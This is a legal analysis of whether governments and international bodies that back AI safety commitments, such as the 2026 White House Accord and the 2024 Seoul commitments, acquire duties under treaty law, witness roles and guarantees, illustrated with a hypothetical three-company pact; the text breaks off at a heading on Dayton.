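# Do states and international bodies that endorse AI safety commitments acquire legal duties?

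## Who signs AI safety commitments and who stands behind them

An AI safety commitment is a written promise, legally binding or not, by several AI companies, several states, or both to take steps to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Since 2023, companies have made a number of these commitments jointly, usually with government officials convening the meeting, announcing the result or adding their own names to the document. An international body can also endorse a commitment, for instance by resolution. The legal questions are whether these backers take on any duties themselves, to whom they owe them, and what consequences they face if a company breaks its promise. No court seems to have answered these questions for an AI commitment, so most of the answer has to come by analogy from general international law, national law and older cases on other subjects.

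### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI of every kind. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Donald Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the older term. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that nearly two dozen technology executives had come to lunch. Six of them signed the accord: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Trump also signed it and posted it on his social network, Truth Social. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) counts two pages, including the page of signatures, while most other accounts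 describe a single page. The subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and "frontier" refers to the most capable current AI models.

The core of the text is four layers of controls and audits, and most of the wording describing them appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. In the first layer, a company uses internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well their behavior matches what it intended ("alignment"), both in training and after release. The text singles out cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without being told to. In the second layer, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. At the top, an independent committee of the company's board receives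 reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with any problems they find.

The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders uses verbs of uneven strength. It opens with a belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It also frames its four layers as a belief, saying "we believe each company should implement" them. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US government negotiator of binding agreements with companies writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had failed to live up to them. Near the end, the companies say that they "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices. The closing sentence, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed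 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full, is firmer about the layers, declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

That last phrase is the nearest thing in the Accord to a promise about the four layers, and its subject is "our companies". Seven people signed, but only six of them signed for a company. Trump told reporters, in a remark that Eastland quotes, "I signed it as president". The "we" of "we believe" may well include him, since all seven signatories can share a belief, but the presidency does not train frontier models or have a board that could appoint an audit committee. The United States government is not the subject of any of these verbs. The sentence about future legislation, that it "may make sense to codify these steps", does not commit anyone to propose a law.

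Lawyers who have read the text reach the same conclusion. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the agreement describes the measures as commitments of the participating companies, and that it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Trump's own account fits this reading. He called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, also quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other", which is not an offer to police them himself. Whether his signature could still amount to a promise by the United States, on some ground outside the text, is a separate question.

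Press accounts are not a reliable guide to the wording of the commitments. Sanger writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The third layer is narrower. Under it, a company should "partner with" an external auditor or evaluator, who carries out assessments. It does not place anyone inside the company or give the evaluator a right to go public.

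The Accord also commits fewer companies than its wording covers. The law firm Crowell & Moring observes, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), that the text purports to speak for everyone "training and deploying frontier models", and that far more companies deploy these models than train them. The six signatories cannot commit the rest, nor can they commit the other guests at the lunch. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

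Voluntary safety commitments were not new in 2026. President Joe Biden had obtained them from many of the same firms in July and September 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters had known voluntary pledges would not be enough, and that Biden had therefore followed up with an executive order. Trump later overrode the order. A government that wants to impose duties on companies or its own agencies has instruments for doing so, and officials who had worked on the joint pledge understood that it was not one of them.

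### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of the AI Seoul Summit, separate the roles of companies and governments more clearly. The summit's co-hosts, the United Kingdom and South Korea, announce in the text that the listed organizations have agreed to the commitments, while the organizations themselves "undertake" to carry them out. The sixteen companies initially listed undertook to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a severe risk as intolerable, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The one-line summary on the UK government's web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also presents the organizations as the ones making the agreement ("Leading AI organisations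 agree"). The page went up on 21 May 2024, and the government had added further organizations to the list by 7 February 2025.

A state or international body that announces a company's agreement to safety commitments is reporting a fact. If the company never agreed, the announcer has misled the public and may have to answer for that. The announcement remains true, however, when a company that did agree later ignores its commitments.

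At Seoul, ministers from 27 states and the European Union adopted their own statement on 22 May 2024, separate from the companies' commitments. They recognized their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI within their own jurisdictions. They also said they were determined to work with companies, researchers and others to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. These statements concern the states' own future work and use fairly soft language. The ministers did not promise to make the sixteen companies keep their commitments, or to do anything in particular if one of them failed to.

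Seoul produced two texts, each with its own set of authors, so it is easy to tell who promised what. The White House named everyone in a single document, which makes it less clear who counts as a "signatory".

### What a name on the page can mean

Accounts of the Accord disagree on how many signatories it has. Hindustan Times reports that only six people signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) likewise write in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that six companies signed and that Trump published the result. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump and the executives signed, but its list of signatories names only the six executives. None of these accounts is wrong, because some count everyone who signed and others count only those who took on commitments, and "signatory" can mean either. Treaty lawyers often use the word differently, for a state that has signed a treaty but has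 not yet ratified it, and so does not yet have to carry it out.

It is better to ask what role a name on the page belongs to, and what act put the signer in that role.

An *undertaking party* is a party that promises in the text to do what the commitment requires. A company or state becomes one when the text names it as the one promising and a person entitled to assent for it does so. For a company, that person is usually a senior executive. For a state, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can assent without showing any special authority. A president therefore has the authority to bind the United States internationally by signing, but the Accord contains no promise by the United States.

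An *endorser* is a state or international body that publicly backs a commitment without being an undertaking party. A press release, speech, vote, social media post or signature is enough. Britain and South Korea became endorsers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by announcing them, without signing. A *host* provides the occasion and venue, and is nearly always an endorser as well, since governments seldom hold a summit for a text they dislike. A host's signature may be only a courtesy or a record of who presided.

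Some endorsers sign as *witnesses*, to attest that the undertaking parties signed or agreed. The words around the signature, such as "witnessed by" or "in the presence of", establish this role. A witness vouches for the signing or agreement that has already happened, not for the later performance of the agreement.

A *guarantor* promises to act or pay if an undertaking party fails to perform. The promise needs to specify which failure triggers it and what the guarantor will then do. Diplomats sometimes use the title without specifying either. A *moral guarantor* is a backer that a text names as guarantor without giving it any legal duty. The text may use the word "moral", or readers may have to infer it because the text gives the guarantor nothing to do. Disputes are much more likely when readers have to infer it.

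A single signer can hold more than one of these roles. If a minister signs a pact as witness, but an earlier clause commits the minister's state to paying for the auditors, the state is an undertaking party as to the money and a witness as to the rest. The label beside a name is good evidence of the signer's role, but one has to read the whole text. The text assigns Trump no task, and "as president" gives his office but not his role. He was plainly host and endorser. One could infer from the circumstances that he was also a witness, but nothing in the wording supports calling him a guarantor.

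### Treaties, companies and kinds of duty

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states or international organizations that is governed by international law and meant to be binding. An *international organization* here means a body that states have set up, normally by treaty, and that exists in law separately from its members. The United Nations qualifies, but the series of AI summits does not, because it has no charter and no legal existence apart from the governments that attend.

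Companies cannot ordinarily be parties to treaties. They are created under national law, and the capacity to make treaties belongs to states and to organizations that states have given it. Treaties can give companies rights, and many investment treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against the state that hosts its investment, but the investor is still not a party. When a government and a company want to bind each other, they normally make a contract, usually governed by national law. The White House Accord could not be a treaty, whatever its wording, because a treaty needs at least two parties with the capacity to make one and only one state signed. The ministerial statement at Seoul had the backing of 27 states and the European Union, which have that capacity, but it contains no sign that the ministers meant to bind their states in law. It is a *non-legally binding agreement*, which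 as such creates no rights or obligations under international law.

A duty can be legal, political or moral. If a state breaks a legal duty under international law, the state to which it owed the duty can demand that it stop and repair the damage. This holds even when no court has jurisdiction over the dispute, as is common between states. A political duty rests on expectation. A government that breaks one can expect protests, a colder reception at the next summit and less trust in its next promise, but not a valid claim for compensation. A moral duty is a matter of conscience and reputation. Trump claimed this kind of force for the Accord when he called it "morally binding", and Eastland's report contrasts his phrase with the plain statement that the document carries no legal weight.

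Governments know how to write enforceable agreements with companies. The writer in Homeland Security News Wire had worked at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for national security risks. When CFIUS allows a deal to proceed on conditions, the agreement setting them out must by law be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. By comparison, the Accord leaves verification, monitoring and enforcement almost entirely to others.

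Whether a commitment binds the companies that sign it is a separate question from whether it binds the states and international bodies that back it. A state could make a binding promise to its neighbors to pay for audits under a wholly voluntary company pledge. Companies could also sign an enforceable contract with each other that a government endorses without taking on any legal duty.

### The three-company pact

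Since real texts mix the roles, an invented case in which each backer does only one thing is easier to reason about.

Three private companies, A, B and C, sign a short pact. Each promises the others not to train any model above a stated capability level until an independent auditor has examined its safeguards and reported on them. Four backers then endorse the pact.

- State E issues a statement through its foreign ministry that welcomes the pact. E's name is nowhere on the document.
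- State W has its foreign minister sign at the foot of the page, below the words "witnessed by".
- State G has its foreign minister sign below the word "guarantor". No clause fixes what a guarantor must do or pay.
- Organization O, an international organization, endorses the pact by a resolution that its member states adopt in its assembly.

A year later, C trains a model well above the level without an audit. A and B have kept to the pact and lost ground to C by waiting. Other governments are annoyed too, since they had put off making their own rules because they trusted the pact.

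C has broken its promise to A and B, and whether they can sue depends on the national law that governs the pact. C's broken promise does not put E, W, G or O in breach of any duty. Anyone who wants to hold a backer responsible must show that the backer itself owed a duty and breached it. The table lists possible sources of such a duty.

| Possible source of a duty | What would have to be true | Whom it might catch |
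|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The backer made a binding written agreement with another state or organization, and promised something in it about the pact | W and G, whose signatures share a page; E or O only through some further document |
| Signature as witness | Attesting to an agreement carries some duty about its performance | W |
| Guarantee | The word "guarantor" contains a promise to act or pay when C fails | G |
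| Unilateral declaration (a public statement by one state that can bind it) | The state's words show a clear will to be bound | E, W, G |
| Estoppel (a rule that stops a state from going back on a clear statement) | Another relied on the statement to its detriment | E, W, G |
| The organization's own law | O's founding treaty gives its resolutions binding force, for O or for its members | O and its member states |
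| Attribution (treating a company's conduct as the conduct of a state) | The state's link to C is close enough, for instance because it directed C to train the model | Any state with such a link |
| Due diligence (a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm by those under its jurisdiction) | C operates under the state's jurisdiction, and the state did too little | Whichever state that is |
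| Domestic law | A national rule on contracts, promises or official conduct gives someone a claim | E, W or G, most likely in its own courts |

Attribution and due diligence, unlike the other entries, do not depend on an endorsement. A state that had never heard of the pact could owe a duty of due diligence if C trained its models there, which is why the facts do not include the location of C's data centers.

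Who brings the claim matters as much as the source of the duty. C's breach harmed A and B, but they are companies, and duties under international law run mostly between states and international organizations. Even if a promise by G binds it towards other states, A may not be able to rely on it directly. If A and B have their own claim against a backer, it is more likely to arise under national law. The disappointed governments can make claims under international law, but they would have to show that someone made them a promise, and the pact itself contains only promises that A, B and C made to one another.

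## What treaty law covers and what it says about outsiders

The strongest legal claim against a state or international body that endorsed an AI commitment would rest on a treaty. The commitment might itself be a treaty to which the endorser is a party, or a state might have taken on duties under other states' AI treaty by endorsing it without joining. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, sets out the rules for both cases. Courts apply most of these rules even to states that never joined the Convention, as customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

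### Telling a treaty from a political text

Article 2 of the Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title and however many documents it comprises. This excludes company pacts, but summit statements are harder to classify. Ministers agree on them in writing and on behalf of states, so the only open question is whether international law governs them. It does if the states intended to be legally bound. The Convention gives no method for determining this intent, so the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has had to develop one.

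*Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978) concerned a press communiqué. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had met in Brussels in May 1975 and announced, without signing anything, that the Court should resolve their dispute over the seabed. Greece then sued alone, and Turkey denied having agreed to that. The judges held that a communiqué can be a binding agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances in which it was drawn up. They found that this one did not allow Greece to sue alone, because Turkey had maintained that the two governments would have to submit the case jointly. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) counts the communiqué among the texts that the Court considered not legally binding. But the judges ruled out only a commitment that would let Greece sue alone, and left the two governments to determine any other effects the communiqué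 might have.

In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, which was mediating, had signed the minutes at a summit in Doha in December 1990. The minutes gave the mediation until May 1991, after which the parties could take their territorial dispute to the ICJ. Bahrain's foreign minister later stated that he had thought he was recording a political understanding, and that his country's constitution did not allow him to commit it on territory by signature alone. The Court found it unnecessary to consider his intentions, because the ministers had signed a text that listed what their governments had agreed to do and did not merely summarize a discussion.

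In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the Court held that a memorandum of understanding was a treaty in force, although Somalia's parliament had voted it down. Many foreign ministries reserve the label "memorandum of understanding" for non-binding texts. In this one, each state agreed not to object to the other's submission to a UN commission on the outer limits of the continental shelf, and a clause provided for entry into force on signature.

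The text in *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea* (2025) looked much more like a treaty than any of these. It was titled "Convention" and had a preamble, ten articles, "High Contracting Parties" and a provision on its own entry into force. Gabon argued that the two countries' presidents had signed it in Bata in September 1974 to settle their land and sea borders and the ownership of three small islands. Nobody could find an original, and the judges assumed, without deciding, that the presidents had signed the copy before them. Equatorial Guinea pointed out that several provisions called for further agreements on those borders, and that the two states had kept negotiating for almost three decades without either mentioning the document. The International Court of Justice (2025) found, by fourteen votes to one, that it was not a treaty having the force of law between them. A commentary on Lexpera Blog stresses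 that the judges looked past the document's form to the states' later conduct and the lack of any clear shared intention to be bound.

Under these cases, courts look at the terms of the text, the circumstances in which the participants drew it up and, as the International Court of Justice (2025) confirmed in the Bata case, what they did afterwards. The weight of each indication varies from case to case. Several that point the same way can be more decisive than any one alone, and the conduct of both sides, if clear and consistent over a long period, may count for more than the conduct of one. The title settles very little. The rank of the signers also settles very little, since a president with the authority to bind a state may sign without intending to bind it. Trump's remark at the signing that the White House Accord was "morally binding" would be relevant evidence of the circumstances if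 a second state had signed with him. Bahrain's minister, by contrast, offered his explanation only after the case had begun, when the text already counted against him.

Registering a document with the United Nations does not determine whether it is a treaty either. The UN registers and publishes treaties, and Gabon registered the Bata text in 2004. When Equatorial Guinea protested, the UN's legal office replied that registration does not make a document a treaty if it was not one already. A real treaty also keeps its force if it is registered late or never, as the Court had held in *Qatar v. Bahrain*. A government therefore could not give an AI declaration more legal weight by registering it with the UN.

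### When a polite reply is enough

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) sets out the facts of Rwanda's claim against the United Kingdom, which an arbitral tribunal decided in May 2026. Britain had agreed to pay Rwanda £50 million in April 2025 and another £50 million in April 2026 under a scheme for relocating asylum seekers. After a change of policy, Britain wanted to be released from both payments. Its officials proposed "a short political NV" (a *note verbale*, the standard letter between a foreign ministry and an embassy) and a technical annex. A British draft said "it is hereby agreed". Rwanda's redraft replaced those words with a respectful request that Rwanda forgo the money, and Britain sent the note in that form on 13 November 2024. The annex proposed that Britain's note and Rwanda's reply would record the two governments' understanding and take effect on the date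 of the reply. Rwanda answered the next day that the arrangements were "acceptable". Three months later, after Britain had imposed measures over the war in eastern Congo, Rwanda announced that it was rescinding the arrangements.

Rwanda argued that "acceptable" meant only capable of being accepted. In its view, an exchange of notes makes a treaty only if both notes contain words of acceptance, words recording an agreement and words about when it takes effect, and its own reply had only the first. A majority of the three arbitrators nevertheless found that Rwanda had agreed in the notes to forgo the payments, according to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal*. The point was open to argument, and Abdel Wahab's *Dissenting and Separate Opinion* (2026) considered the exchange under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, which covers treaties made by exchanging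 documents. The two governments also knew how to cooperate without legal force. The law firm Aceris Law notes that they first set out the relocation scheme in a 2022 memorandum that was not binding in international law.

The award suggests that states backing AI commitments risk binding themselves more through letters to other governments than through public endorsements. A foreign ministry that publicly welcomes a company pact is not answering a proposal. But if one government proposes sharing the cost of auditing AI companies and another government's ministry replies in writing that the plan is "acceptable", the two may have made a treaty, even if officials on both sides call the exchange political.

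### The International Law Commission's draft conclusions

States have come to rely heavily on texts that they do not mean to be binding, and in 2023 the International Law Commission took up the subject. The Commission is a body of legal experts, elected by the UN General Assembly to develop and codify international law, and it prepared the draft from which states negotiated the Vienna Convention. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that members provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements on 5 June 2026 and approved the relevant chapter of their annual report on 27 July. The five conclusions come with commentaries, according to the Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026), and the Commission issued the final report on 14 September. The conclusions do not bind states, and the set is unfinished. In 2027 Mathias Forteau, the Commission's rapporteur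 on the topic, is to propose a list of indicators of intention and conclusions on the legal side effects of non-binding agreements.

Draft conclusion 1 limits the project to providing "elements of clarification", and draft conclusion 2 does not affect the internal procedures that states and organizations follow when drafting these texts. Draft conclusion 3 contains the definition of a non-legally binding agreement given above, which covers only written agreements between states, between international organizations, or between the two. The words "as such" in the definition allow for indirect effects. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), the drafting committee chair's statement presenting the text, explains that a non-binding agreement may still help to interpret a treaty and may be binding under the national law of one of its participants.

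Draft conclusion 4 follows the ICJ's approach. Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the participants intended to be bound. They may state their intention expressly. If they did not, one can infer it from various elements, which have to be assessed as a whole and separately for each agreement. Forteau had proposed "in the absence of any intention", but the committee changed "any" to "an" to make clear that it meant a shared intention. One government's private belief that it was signing a treaty would therefore not make the text a treaty for the others.

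Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that ILC members Penelope Ridings, George Rodrigo Bandeira Galindo and Fife himself urged caution about relying too heavily on the Bata judgment, because the issue there was whether the document was a treaty or just a draft of one. The caution seems justified for AI summits, because ministers who issue a summit declaration have usually finished the text, and the doubt is over what kind of text they meant it to be. Long silence is also weaker evidence against treaty status for a summit declaration than for a supposed border treaty, which states would have every reason to cite.

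Draft conclusion 5 deals with clauses stating that an agreement is not legally binding. Forteau originally proposed that an express indication by all the parties, in either direction, would be "sufficient" to identify their intention. The committee confined the conclusion to clauses that deny binding force and weakened their effect to "normally sufficient". Fife gives the main reason for the weaker wording, which is that the rest of the agreement may contradict the clause, for example by sending disputes to a tribunal whose decisions are final. Some members also worried that the clause would let states write firm obligations and then deny them, and Santalova adds that people without legal training often draft these agreements. Members disagreed over whether the clause should at least create a presumption that the agreement is not binding. Several opposed drawing any inference from a missing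 clause, so a summit statement without a disclaimer is not a treaty by default.

An agreement may also be binding in part. Santalova mentions two codes of conduct against piracy and other crime at sea that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each: on mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code, and on consultations in the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code. In his third report, Forteau took the view that any such provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but after members raised these examples he promised to deal with the exceptions in the commentary. An AI declaration could easily take this form, with a page of aspirations and one binding duty to notify other states of serious incidents. A state that meant to endorse only the aspirations would need to check the text for such a duty.

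The Commission left out agreements with private entities. Draft conclusion 3 covers agreements by government organs, territorial units, and state "agencies or instrumentalities", so a memorandum between two governments' AI testing institutes could count. Fife explains that the committee dropped the phrase "other entities", found in earlier texts on state immunity, because readers might take it to include private ones. The White House Accord, between one government and six companies, and the three-company pact are therefore outside the project, which leaves open what legal effect such pacts have. The most useful authority on a pact between companies in which governments take an interest is a 1952 judgment.

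### The company contract that Britain called a treaty

In November 1932 Persia (now Iran) cancelled the oil concession of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British company in which the British government held most of the shares. Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN. The Council appointed the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, to report on it. With his help, the two governments agreed to suspend the proceedings while the company negotiated directly with Persia. The company and Persia signed a new concession in April 1933, and the Council took the dispute off its agenda after Beneš reported that it was over.

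In 1951 Iran nationalized its oil industry, and Britain sued at the ICJ. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in part, through a declaration it ratified in 1932. The judges read the declaration as covering only disputes about treaties that Iran had accepted after that ratification, so Britain needed a later treaty. It argued, among other things, that the 1933 oil concession was both a contract between Iran and the oil company and a promise by Iran to Britain to respect the company's rights, because the concession had ended a dispute between the two governments before an international body.

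The Court rejected this in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952) and held, by nine votes to five, that it had no jurisdiction. The concession was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation", and Britain was not a party to it. The contract's only purpose was to regulate relations between Iran and the company, not relations between the two governments. The League's part in bringing the contract about made no difference, because Britain, in going to the League, had only exercised its right of diplomatic protection, a state's right to take up a claim on behalf of one of its nationals. Even the Court's British judge, Arnold McNair, agreed that it had no jurisdiction.

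Britain argued that Iran owed it a duty, whereas anyone suing the endorser of an AI commitment would argue that the endorser owes one. The judgment covers both situations. The judges observed that Iran could not claim from Britain the rights it had against the company under the contract, and that Britain could not demand that Iran perform towards Britain what it had promised to the company. Britain was therefore not bound by the company's obligations under the contract, even though it owned most of the company and had brought the company's dispute to an international body. An AI summit host usually has a weaker connection to the companies than Britain had to this one.

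The case differs from the three-company AI pact in two ways. Iran was a party to the concession, so Britain could at least rely on a state's promise. The pact contains only promises by companies, which makes the argument for a hidden treaty even weaker. However, neither Britain nor the League signed the concession, whereas the foreign ministers of States W and G both signed the pact. The Court's reasoning suggests that the two states have still made no agreement with each other if nothing in the pact regulates relations between them. Whether the words beside the ministers' names change this depends on the law on witnesses and guarantees.

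Governments can make their own agreement alongside a company's contract. When a group of oil companies planned a pipeline from Baku to the Turkish coast in the late 1990s, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Turkey signed a treaty with each other and separate contracts with the companies. States that broker an AI pact could likewise sign a short treaty in which each promises the others to make its own companies comply. If they have not done so, it is difficult to argue that the company pact served as a treaty between them.

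### What a treaty can do to a state outside it

At least one treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. A state that is not party to a treaty is a *third state*, and Articles 34 to 37 of the Vienna Convention determine what rights and obligations it can have under that treaty.

Article 34 sets out the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The next articles explain what counts as consent and are much stricter about obligations than about rights.

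Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intended the provision "to be the means of establishing the obligation" and the third state expressly accepts that obligation in writing. Most treaties impose duties on "the parties" or "each party". A third state cannot become bound by such a provision by expressing support for it, because the parties never offered the duty to outsiders. A state that wants to take on those duties can normally join the treaty. The requirement of written acceptance rules out speeches, silence and applause at a summit. Many documents also fail this requirement, because the state must accept the obligation itself, and general approval of the treaty is not enough.

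When both conditions hold, there are in effect two agreements. When the Commission drafted the rule in 1966, it explained that the third state's duty rests on a collateral agreement with the parties rather than on the original treaty. This helps explain the rule's strictness, since the third state must consent to the second agreement as it would to any other.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, had already applied this idea to a state that accepted only part of a treaty. In the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, the victors declared that the arrangements for a neutral zone in Savoy, and for customs-free zones along the French border with Switzerland, no longer suited present conditions. Switzerland, which was not a party, had sent France a note accepting the change to the neutral zone but making a reservation about the customs zones. France later abolished the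 customs zones and relied on the treaty. In the *Free Zones* case (1932), the Court held that the provision bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it, and used the note to determine that extent. An endorser today can similarly state which paragraphs it accepts and which it merely notes.

Rights are easier to acquire than duties. Under Article 36, a third state gains a right if the parties intended to give it to that state, to a group that includes it or to all states, and if the third state assents. The law presumes assent unless something indicates the contrary or the treaty provides otherwise. If the parties to an AI treaty agreed to send warnings of dangerous model failures to every government, a state that had ignored the negotiations could still claim them. A state that uses such a right must comply with any conditions attached to it. If the treaty required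 recipients to keep the warnings confidential, for example, a government that asked for one would have to do so. An outsider can thus acquire something close to a duty without accepting one in writing, although it can avoid the condition by not using the right.

Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted an obligation, revoking or modifying it requires the consent of both the parties and the third state, unless they agreed otherwise. For example, a government that has accepted a duty to inspect its data centers cannot drop it after an election by announcing that it was never a party. A third state's right has less protection, because the parties may withdraw it unless it is established that they meant it to be irrevocable or open to change only with the third state's consent.

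Article 38 also leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will bind outsiders by becoming customary law, whether or not they have endorsed it. This would require widespread and consistent practice by states that regarded the rule as law. Rules on auditing frontier models are too recent, and state practice on them too uneven, for anyone to claim with much confidence that they have become customary law.

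In 1986 states adopted a second Vienna Convention, for treaties to which international organizations are parties. It has not received the thirty-five state ratifications it needs to enter into force, but lawyers commonly treat its main rules as a guide to custom. Under those rules, a treaty cannot create obligations or rights for a third organization without its consent, and acceptance of an obligation must be express and in writing, as it must for states. The organization's own rules govern how it accepts an obligation or assents to a right. Unlike a state's, its assent to a right is not presumed. Organization O's resolution welcoming a treaty would therefore bind O only if it amounted to acceptance of a particular obligation and O's assembly was the organ entitled to accept it.

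### Why the duty of signatories does not reach endorsers

A state can owe a duty under a treaty it has signed but not ratified, and someone might try to extend this to endorsers. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has consented to be bound and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided entry into force is not unduly delayed. The United States signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court in December 2000, and in May 2002 it wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to join. The usual explanation is that the letter was meant to end its duty under Article 18.

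The duty in Article 18 not to defeat a treaty's purpose protects other states between a state's provisional signature and its decision whether to join. The argument for extending this duty to endorsers is that they, like signatories, have publicly associated themselves with the treaty and should not then sabotage it. But an endorser has no pending decision to ratify, and the other states have no reason to treat it as a future party. Signing "as witness" does not change this, because such a signature is not subject to ratification. Company pacts and non-binding declarations are not treaties, so the duty does not apply to them.

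Even if Article 18 did apply, it would only prohibit acts that made the treaty pointless, such as helping companies destroy the records needed for audits that the treaty required. A signatory that had not yet organized any audits would not be in breach.

### State E under both sets of rules

State E only welcomed the three-company pact in a statement. The pact is not a treaty, and neither is the statement, because E made it alone. If A and B complain that C trained its model without an audit, they cannot point to any treaty that E has broken.

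Suppose next that three states, X, Y and Z, turn the pact's rule into a treaty. Each must prevent companies on its territory from training a model above the stated level before an independent auditor has reported. E issues the same statement, this time welcoming the treaty, and C moves its training run to E. X protests that E has broken its word.

E has a strong answer under Article 35. The treaty places duties only on X, Y and Z, so it fails the condition that the parties intend to create an obligation for an outsider. E's statement is in writing, but welcoming a treaty does not amount to accepting an obligation under it. Either reason would be enough. E may have behaved badly, and X may trust its next statement less, but X has no claim under the treaty.

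The result would be different if the treaty also allowed any other state with large data centers to accept the audit duty by writing to the parties, and E's foreign minister wrote to X, Y and Z: "E accepts the obligation in Article 4 for all training runs on its territory." E would then be bound by Article 4 but not by the rest of the treaty, and it could not withdraw without the consent of X, Y and Z unless they had all agreed otherwise. If the minister had written only that E "supports the aims of Article 4", E would probably still not be bound, because expressing support, however strongly, is not the same as accepting a duty.

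E can acquire rights more easily than duties. If X, Y and Z had agreed to give their auditors' reports to any state that asked, E could ask for them even if it had never endorsed the treaty.

### How far the analogy holds for company pacts

Articles 34 to 37 apply to treaties between states, so they do not cover a pact between companies. Article 34 therefore does not release State E from duties under the three-company pact. This rules out only the argument that an endorser is free *because* of Article 34.

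The conclusion does not depend on that article. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil*, seventeen years before the Vienna Convention, the Court decided that a contract with a company created no legal relationship between two governments, and it based this on the contract itself and who its parties were. National contract law generally follows the same principle, since two people cannot impose a duty on a third by agreeing between themselves. States can make international law by agreement, but even they cannot impose a duty on another state without its consent. It would be strange if three companies, which lack that power, could do so because a foreign ministry had praised their pact.

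The analogy is less reliable on questions of form. Article 35's writing requirement applies to duties that other states have put into a treaty and offered to an outsider. A state's own promise can bind it even when a minister makes it only orally. One therefore cannot safely infer from Article 35 that an endorser of a company pact owes nothing unless it has accepted a duty in writing.

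## Signing as a witness or moral guarantor

State W's foreign minister signed the three-company pact on the same page as the companies, below the words "witnessed by", so State W cannot argue that it had no part in the document. That signature is the first place to look for a legal duty, but whether it creates one depends on what a witness attests.

### What a witness attests

In private law, a witness to a signature has a limited role. Under English law, for example, an individual who makes a deed (a formal document that can bind its maker even if nobody gives anything in return) has to sign it in front of a witness, who then signs too. The witness is there to provide evidence that this person signed the document, in case the signer later denies it. The witness need not have read the deed, and if the signer fails to pay what it promises, the creditor cannot collect from the witness. A witness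 who falsely claims to have been present may well be liable for that lie.

The words "witnessed by" at the foot of a page normally cover only the signatures, but diplomatic and commercial witnesses sometimes use a longer formula that can cover the agreement itself or the commitment that the signers declared. Neither version covers performance, and a witness who wants to promise that has to use other words. Signing as a witness also does not imply approval of the contents. However, a government that sends its foreign minister to a signing ceremony usually does approve and usually wants people to notice, which makes it an endorser as well.

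The Vienna Convention has no provision on witnesses. The best evidence comes from peace agreements, because outsiders often sign them and the drafters tend to sort signers carefully by role. The *Juba Agreement for Peace in Sudan*, for example, lists signatories, witnesses and guarantors separately.

### The witnesses at Dayton

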